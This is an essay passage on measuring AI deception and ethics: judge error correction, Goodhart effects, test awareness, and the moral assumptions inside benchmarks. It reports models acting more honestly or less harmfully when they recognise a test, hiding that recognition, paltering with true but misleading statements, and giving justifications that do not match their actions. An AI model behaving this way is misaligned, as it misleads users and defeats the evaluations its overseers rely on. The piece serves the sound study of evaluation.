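A judge that does affect the score can still distort it badly when the behaviour is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the error with two numbers. For a test of deception, sensitivity is the share of deceptive conversations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of honest ones that it leaves alone. If θ is the true rate of deception, then on average

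flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a letting assistant deceives tenants in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 200 | 180 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The judge labels about 95% of the conversations correctly, but it flags 6.7% of them when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the flagged rate falls only to 5.85%, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is.

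False alarms cause most of the error in the score because honest conversations far outnumber deceptive ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about harmful posts online. If the judge in the letting example caught only half of the deceptions, it would still flag 5.9% of conversations. Halving its false alarms instead would lower the figure to 4.25%.

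Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the true rate.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have also labelled, and small errors in those estimates can change the corrected rate substantially. If she put the specificity at 93.5% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 0.2%, and if she put it at 96.5%, the rate would be 3.7%. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive labelled conversations, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable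 when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. For a judge that never flags anything, sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the true rate could be anything.

More human labels make the corrected rate more precise, but for a behaviour this rare they may also make the judge unnecessary. If people labelled 5,100 randomly chosen conversations, about 5,000 of them would be honest, and the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The share of deceptive conversations among those 5,100 would give an estimate with a margin of about 0.4 points, without using the judge.

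Evaluators should check the judge separately on each AI system they compare. Measuring its error rates once and reusing them would save effort, but this works only if the rates are the same for every system, and the ASSERT results suggest they are not. Two judges with fixed error rates that both do better than chance should rank systems in the same order, apart from sampling error. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ranked each other's transcripts in opposite orders, by wide margins, so the error rates of at least one of them probably vary between systems.

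### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A score usually depends on the concept it is meant to measure and on other things, and anyone trying to raise it will change whichever is easiest. A developer could raise the letting assistant's MASK score by training it to admit that the heating is broken, or by training it to replace "the heating works" with "residents love how cosy it is". Both remove the lie, but the second lets the landlord keep signing leases. A developer who can choose the judge can raise a score even more easily. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Grok 4.3 as the judge raised the ASSERT score from 82% to 95% without any change to the system.

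*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes cases from tests of ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks. Some developers are also thought to choose training examples that closely resemble the questions in a well-known programming test, which has much the same effect as memorising the answers.

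Keeping test questions private makes them harder to memorise, provided everyone with access can be trusted. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and gave only a verbal promise not to train on it. But secrecy does not help when the definition itself has a gap. An assistant that has learned to palter, or mislead with true statements, will do well on MASK questions it has never seen.

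### When the model recognises the test

A test result predicts a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Monitoring it in ordinary use is also getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports signs from its pre-deployment testing that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

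There is evidence that noticing a test can change what a model does, though it does not necessarily do so. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes experiments in which researchers directly altered a model's awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it.

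Suppose the letting assistant recognises 80% of tests and is always honest in those, but misleads half of the tenants it believes are real. Its measured rate of deception would be 10%. Correcting for the judge's errors would not help, because the judge would have labelled every transcript correctly.

Evaluators cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK institute but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A better check is to build some tests from real conversations, remove the signs that give a test away, and see whether the score changes.

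## Moral assumptions inside the formulas

Better judges and better-disguised tests make a score more accurate, but they cannot show whether the definition behind it rests on acceptable moral assumptions. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) goes further and argues that benchmarking ethics is impossible.

### The case against benchmarking ethics

A benchmark combines a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. The argument has four steps:

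- Scoring an answer requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to compare it with.
- In ethics, a ground truth requires moral facts that people can know.
- Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts, so researchers may not take them for granted.
- Even if there are, test cases cannot cover the situations that a system will meet in the world.

Moral realists hold that "murder is wrong" is true or false whatever anyone thinks about it. Emotivists hold that it expresses a feeling, like booing, and so is neither true nor false. Error theorists think it makes a factual claim, but that all such moral claims are false because there are no objective values.

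LaCroix and Luccioni criticize the use of the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, as a benchmark. A developer could use the answers to score a car's software by how often it agrees with the majority, but they show only what people say they would choose, which doesn't directly establish what a car ought to do. They also object to using moral dilemmas as test questions, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer.

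A ground truth does not require moral facts. Spelling tests and driving theory tests have right answers, even though these rest on conventions and laws that people made. An evaluator could likewise mark a model against a written code of conduct, but a high score would show that the model is ethical only if the code is right.

The dispute over moral realism leaves open the possibility that there are moral facts. The conclusion that benchmarking ethics is impossible, and not merely presumptuous, therefore depends on the last step of the argument. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a chess program in an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, whereas other systems can hurt people. This matters a great deal for rare, serious failures. If an assistant gives lethal advice in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, yet it will happen about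 ten times in every million conversations. Such gaps in coverage limit how far a score generalises, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure. Tests of medical diagnosis have the same gaps, and few people conclude that diagnostic accuracy can't be measured.

A better reason to doubt ground truth in ethics doesn't depend on a theory of moral facts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about moral problems, so someone has to combine their judgements, and different methods give different results. The combined judgement can even be inconsistent. Suppose three annotators apply a simple version of the definition of material misrepresentation that Fogliato and colleagues used. A reply counts as a material misrepresentation if it implied something false and if correcting it would have changed the tenant's decision.

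| Annotator | Implied something false? | Correction would have changed her decision? | Material misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The reply counts as a misrepresentation if the evaluator takes a majority vote on each condition, but not if she takes one on the overall label. The results differ even though the annotators were not judging whether the reply was wrong.

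### Deceptive and wrong

Scoring deception requires only a definition that people agree to use. Moral facts do not determine whether a reply moved a tenant's beliefs away from the truth, so the argument against benchmarking ethics does not apply to belief misalignment or MASK as measurements.

Identifying a deception does not settle whether it was wrong. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* on testing moral competence, by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, and gives the example of lying to one's spouse about a surprise party. This is a lie under the usual definitions, but few people object to it. A test of wrongness would need to specify which reasons excuse a lie, and people disagree about that much more than about whether the spouse was deceived.

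LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers stop calling models ethical and instead make claims of the form "model M aligns with values V in context C". For the letting assistant, V might be that tenants can rely on what it tells them about a flat's condition, and C might be online enquiries in one country. A developer who makes such a claim has to say whose values the model serves. Car buyers, for instance, may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, which gives manufacturers a reason to sell that policy as the ethical one.

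The proposal improves reporting, but a claim that a system aligns with values V can be true even when V is terrible. An assistant that misleads people into renting cold flats may align perfectly with the values of a dishonest landlord, so readers still have to judge V for themselves. LaCroix and Luccioni also call values "unambiguously relative", which a moral realist would dispute if it means that no values are better than others. A safer reading is that the values in a score always come from somebody.

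### Words that describe and evaluate

Measuring deception first and judging its wrongness later works only if the two can be separated. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew attention to "thick" concepts, such as cruelty, courage and selfishness, which seem to describe and evaluate at once, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, Williams thought that facts about the world guide how people apply a thick concept, and that applying it often gives someone a reason to act. For example, an act is selfish only if the person puts herself first, and calling it selfish normally counts against it.

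Some philosophers think a thick concept divides into a description and an evaluation. For them, "selfish" might mean something like "bad in a certain way because of putting oneself first". John McDowell argued against this division. His argument implies that an outsider who cannot even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" could not learn to apply the word correctly to new cases, because no neutral description picks out just the things that insiders call lewd.

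An LLM judge with a neutrally worded scoring guide may be in a similar position. If McDowell's argument holds for "deceptive", the guide will eventually classify some cases differently from ordinary use, however many criteria the evaluator adds. Omissions give this some support, since whether silence about broken heating is deceptive seems to depend on what a tenant is entitled to expect. But an evaluator only needs a definition that is close enough for her purpose, which is all Carnap asked of an explication. A judge trained on an enormous amount of human writing may also be less of an outsider than someone who has only the scoring guide.

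Philippa Foot argued that a description can be enough to establish an evaluation. On her view, nobody can consistently accept that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect and deny that it was rude. If "deceptive" worked like this, meeting a formal definition would show that a reply was bad in some way. The usual answer is that a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, even though the word "lewd" suggests condemnation. Similarly, in the surprise party case, someone can agree that the husband intentionally gave his wife a false belief and see nothing bad in it.

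Deception can therefore be defined in largely descriptive terms. The definition for causal games refers only to beliefs, intentions and falsehood, and it covers a poker bluff as well as a fraud. Borderline cases still require moral judgement, mainly to decide which omissions count as deception.

Harm is harder to separate from value judgments. Even the morally neutral definition by Beckers and colleagues needs a utility, which reflects a view about what is good for a person, and a default, which usually reflects a view about what that person is entitled to expect.

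### Findings with values in them

Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* uses the term "mixed claim" for a causal or statistical claim in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. "The new training reduced harm to tenants by 40%" would also be a mixed claim, although it sounds like an ordinary empirical finding.

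The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such judgements out of science. A researcher can avoid taking a position on what harm is by making the claim conditional, for example "If harm is a loss compared with an honest answer, the training reduced harm by 40%."

Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which "if" to study. The community's view will not settle it, because its members disagree, and there are too many views to study them all. Researchers might leave the choice to philosophers, but value judgements come up throughout a study, and people who know the facts are often well placed to make them. For example, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how growing up in institutions had affected orphans.

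Conditional claims are more useful in AI evaluation than this reply suggests. Once an evaluator has estimated how well each outcome would turn out for the tenants, a computer can quickly calculate the harm under a thousand different defaults. But she still has to decide what goes into those estimates, and most readers will remember only the headline number.

Alexandrova worries that scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they are making a value judgement at all. She quotes a UK Treasury economist who insisted that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes three rules to address these dangers: researchers should make their value assumptions explicit, check whether their findings hold up despite disagreement about those assumptions, and consult the people concerned.

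The letting case shows why checking for disagreement is worthwhile. The misleading reply harms the tenant under any default that is easy to defend, but a modest change in the weight given to her can reverse the result for total well-being.

Openness alone does not make a measure fair. If a developer announced that its measure counts a tenant's losses at a tenth of a landlord's gains, tenants would understand the score and still have a complaint. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova makes legitimacy depend on openness, including the relevant parties, and attending to conflicts of values. If tenants and landlords still want different weights after consultation, the evaluator can publish a score under each set of weights, which is more informative than a compromise that neither group accepts.

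### What a weighted sum assumes

A common way to combine different faults is to give each a weight and add them up. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to score how models reason about moral dilemmas. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases and weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response gains points for meeting positive criteria and loses points for meeting negative ones.

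An average case has 23 criteria, whose absolute weights add up to about 52. An otherwise perfect response with one critically detrimental piece of advice therefore scores about 94 out of 100, while one with no bad advice that omits three points, each with a weight of 2, scores about 88. Someone who followed the bad advice would probably reject that ranking, even if whoever set the weights might accept it.

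Adding faults assumes that they are commensurable, meaning that they can all be measured on one scale, so that enough of one equals a given amount of another. Suppose assistant A deceives ten users and leaks one user's private data, while assistant B deceives four and leaks the data of two. If a deception counts as 1 and a leak as w, A scores 10 + w and B scores 4 + 2w. B ranks as better when w is below 6 and as worse when w is above 6.

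People can often rank wrongs without giving them numerical weights. Someone may be sure that betraying a friend is worse than breaking a promise to a stranger, yet find it absurd to ask how many broken promises equal one betrayal. A defender of weights can reply that anyone choosing between a system that deceives more and one that leaks more is already trading deceptions against leaks, and that a number makes the trade visible. That is a good reply when someone must choose one of the two. But a regulator can also set a separate limit for each wrong and reject any system that exceeds either, without deciding how many deceptions equal one leak.

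### Fewer deceptions, or none of one's own

Adding up violations also treats a prohibition as a quantity to reduce. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished the goal of minimising violations of people's rights from a side constraint, which forbids a person to violate rights even when doing so would reduce the total number of violations.

Suppose the letting assistant foresees that, if the flat stays empty, it will mislead two more applicants tomorrow. Misleading today's tenant would fill the flat and result in one deception instead of two. An assistant that aims to minimise deceptions would lie to her, but one that treats honesty as a constraint would not, because expecting to deceive people tomorrow doesn't justify deceiving someone today. Nozick's reason for such constraints, like Rawls's for objecting to sums of well-being, is that people are separate individuals,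 and sacrificing the tenant for the other applicants uses her as a means to their benefit.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find this puzzling. If deception is bad enough to forbid, two deceptions are worse than one, and tomorrow's applicants will have the same complaint today's tenant would have had. A rule that lets more people be deceived seems to be more about keeping the agent innocent than about protecting the victims. A defender of constraints can answer that the tenant is entitled to honesty from whoever is dealing with her, and that this entitlement is not a claim about how many deceptions there should be. The answer is coherent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks only outcomes matter.

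Consequentialists can still give practical reasons to build assistants that follow the constraint against lying. If a lie today has a probability p of preventing two deceptions, it reduces the expected number of deceptions only when p is above 0.5, and a system that relies on its own forecasts may badly overestimate p. People would also find it hard to rely on an assistant that lies whenever it predicts good results.

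People can count violations without endorsing the commission of one to prevent others. Police forces, for example, count murders without thinking that an officer may commit one to prevent two. The count conflicts with constraints when a developer uses it as a training objective, because training then rewards any violation that prevents more than one other.

### Turning a constraint into mathematics

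A formula can represent a constraint by giving extra weight to the agent's own present deceptions. As with the penalty on harm, a fixed weight does not ban them. If misleading today's tenant counts as 3 and each later deception as 1, the assistant will still mislead the tenant to prevent four later deceptions.

If an assistant gives its own deceptions infinite weight, that exception disappears. But nearly every reply has some chance of misleading someone, so the assistant would minimize that chance above all else, even if it had to give useless answers.

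A developer could instead forbid any reply with more than, say, a 5% chance of deceiving. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out a difficulty with such thresholds. Two replies that each carry an independent 4% chance are both permitted, but the chance that at least one deceives is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which exceeds the limit. Whether the pair is permitted therefore depends on whether the developer applies the rule to individual replies or to whole conversations.

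Another option is to remove every forbidden action and maximise utility among the rest. Sahbane and colleagues did this when their program rejected all the deceptive policies in the war game. This method satisfies the constraint exactly, as long as at least one permitted action remains and the definition of deception is right.

Some constraints apply only to what an agent intends. LaCroix and Luccioni describe two well-known cases. In one, a bystander can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A simple utilitarian would act in both cases, and a Kantian would at least refuse to push the man. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push the man.

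The doctrine of double effect, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, is one explanation. It permits an act with a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad. The counterfactual test for intention can check some of these conditions. If the man on the side track were certain to survive, the bystander would still pull the switch, so she does not intend his death. On the footbridge, the plan works only if the trolley hits the man.

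In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote conditions like these in a formal logic, so that a program could check whether an action meets them. Their version still uses a weighted sum, because it requires the good effects to exceed the bad by more than a set amount, but the sum can no longer justify an act that uses harm as a means.

The doctrine also distinguishes between foreseeing that someone will form a false belief and relying on that belief. An assistant might state the monthly rent accurately, knowing that a few readers will take it for the weekly rent, but their mistake doesn't serve its purpose. "Residents love how cosy it is" persuades a tenant to sign only if the tenant draws the false conclusion.

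### Whose judgements set the numbers?

People write the labels, weights and defaults that these formulas use. Of the 53 experts who wrote the MoReBench criteria, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. None came from Africa, China or the Middle East. Chiu and colleagues had a second expert review each set of criteria, and they checked whether the criteria favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two groups of arguments averaged scores of 0.53 and 0.55. The similar scores are good evidence against a large bias toward either conclusion, but they don't show whether philosophers in Lagos or Beijing would have chosen the same criteria.

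Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 49 based their test cases on an explicit ethical or conceptual framework. Almost all these frameworks came from Western philosophy or psychology. The exceptions included a paper that drew on ancient Sanskrit tales.

People can also keep using labels after forgetting the judgement that produced them. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that uses an automated classifier, Perspective, to decide which text is toxic. It became a standard part of larger test suites despite known biases, and people came to treat its scores as facts about toxicity.

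These choices would matter less if people everywhere made the same moral judgements. The Moral Machine collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in most places preferred to save more lives over fewer. But the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in Latin America. The participants were volunteers and disproportionately young men, so the figures do not represent whole populations.

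In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles whether doctors should tell a patient that she has cancer that has spread. About 87% of European Americans and 88% of African Americans said yes, compared with 65% of Mexican Americans and 47% of Korean Americans. If an AI medical assistant stayed silent at a family's request, most people in some of these groups would say it misled the patient by omission, while about half of the Korean Americans would say it behaved properly.

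The *Nature* paper suggests that the world may need culture-specific tests of moral competence. Such tests would catch some errors that a single standard misses. But in the cancer survey, nearly half of the Korean Americans wanted doctors to tell the patient, so a default based on ethnicity would be wrong for almost as many of them as it would be right for. Where the assistant can ask a patient beforehand how much she wants to know, her answer is a better default than any group's average.

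### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

Because reasonable people reach different moral verdicts, some researchers now score the reasoning behind them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that testing verdicts alone cannot show whether a model can produce moral reasoning to support them. In MoReBench, models on average satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against one another. When Chiu and colleagues asked models to reason within a particular moral theory, the models did better with Kantian ethics and utilitarianism (about 65% each) than with virtue ethics (58%).

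Scoring a model's reasons still requires someone to decide what good reasoning includes. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had a model check 11,450 of the MoReBench criteria against the benchmark's own instruction that a criterion should not depend on one line of argument. They rewrote the 44% that failed and scored the same responses again. The average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

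Zhu and Lazar conclude that much of the apparent weakness in the models came from how people wrote the criteria. The jump in scores shows how much the wording matters, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because general criteria are easier to satisfy than specific ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored within one point of GPT-5.4 both before and after the rewriting. Either model size makes little difference to this kind of reasoning, or neither set of criteria detects what the larger model does better.

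In another test, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own criteria. The criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human-written criteria. Across 100 cases, the criteria from 11 models included deception or manipulation 185 times when the human author's did not, while the reverse happened 23 times. Listing considerations is easier than weighing them, but these results suggest that models could help human authors notice what they have left out.

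*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models using the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised for people. Nearly all the explanations fell into the top two stages, which few human adults reach and which involve appeals to general principles. In some models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models picked up mature moral language in alignment training, though its evidence for that cause is only correlational. Kohlberg's scheme also contains a value judgement, because it ranks appeals to principle above appeals to loyalty or social order.

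Most tests also pick out the morally relevant facts for the model, by describing a dilemma in a few sentences that contain little else. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-experts on cases like these, but that several did significantly worse than people when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. A tenant's enquiry is more like the second kind. She may mention her asthma in the middle of a long message about parking, and nobody will tell the assistant that her asthma makes the broken heating more serious.

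Snoswell and colleagues propose that evaluators ask whether a model is reasonable rather than whether its verdicts are correct. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Consistency is the easiest of these to test without settling a moral dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that the day of the week doesn't affect whether deceit is acceptable, so an evaluator can change the day in a scenario and check whether the verdict changes. But an assistant that misled people every day would pass that test, so someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable.
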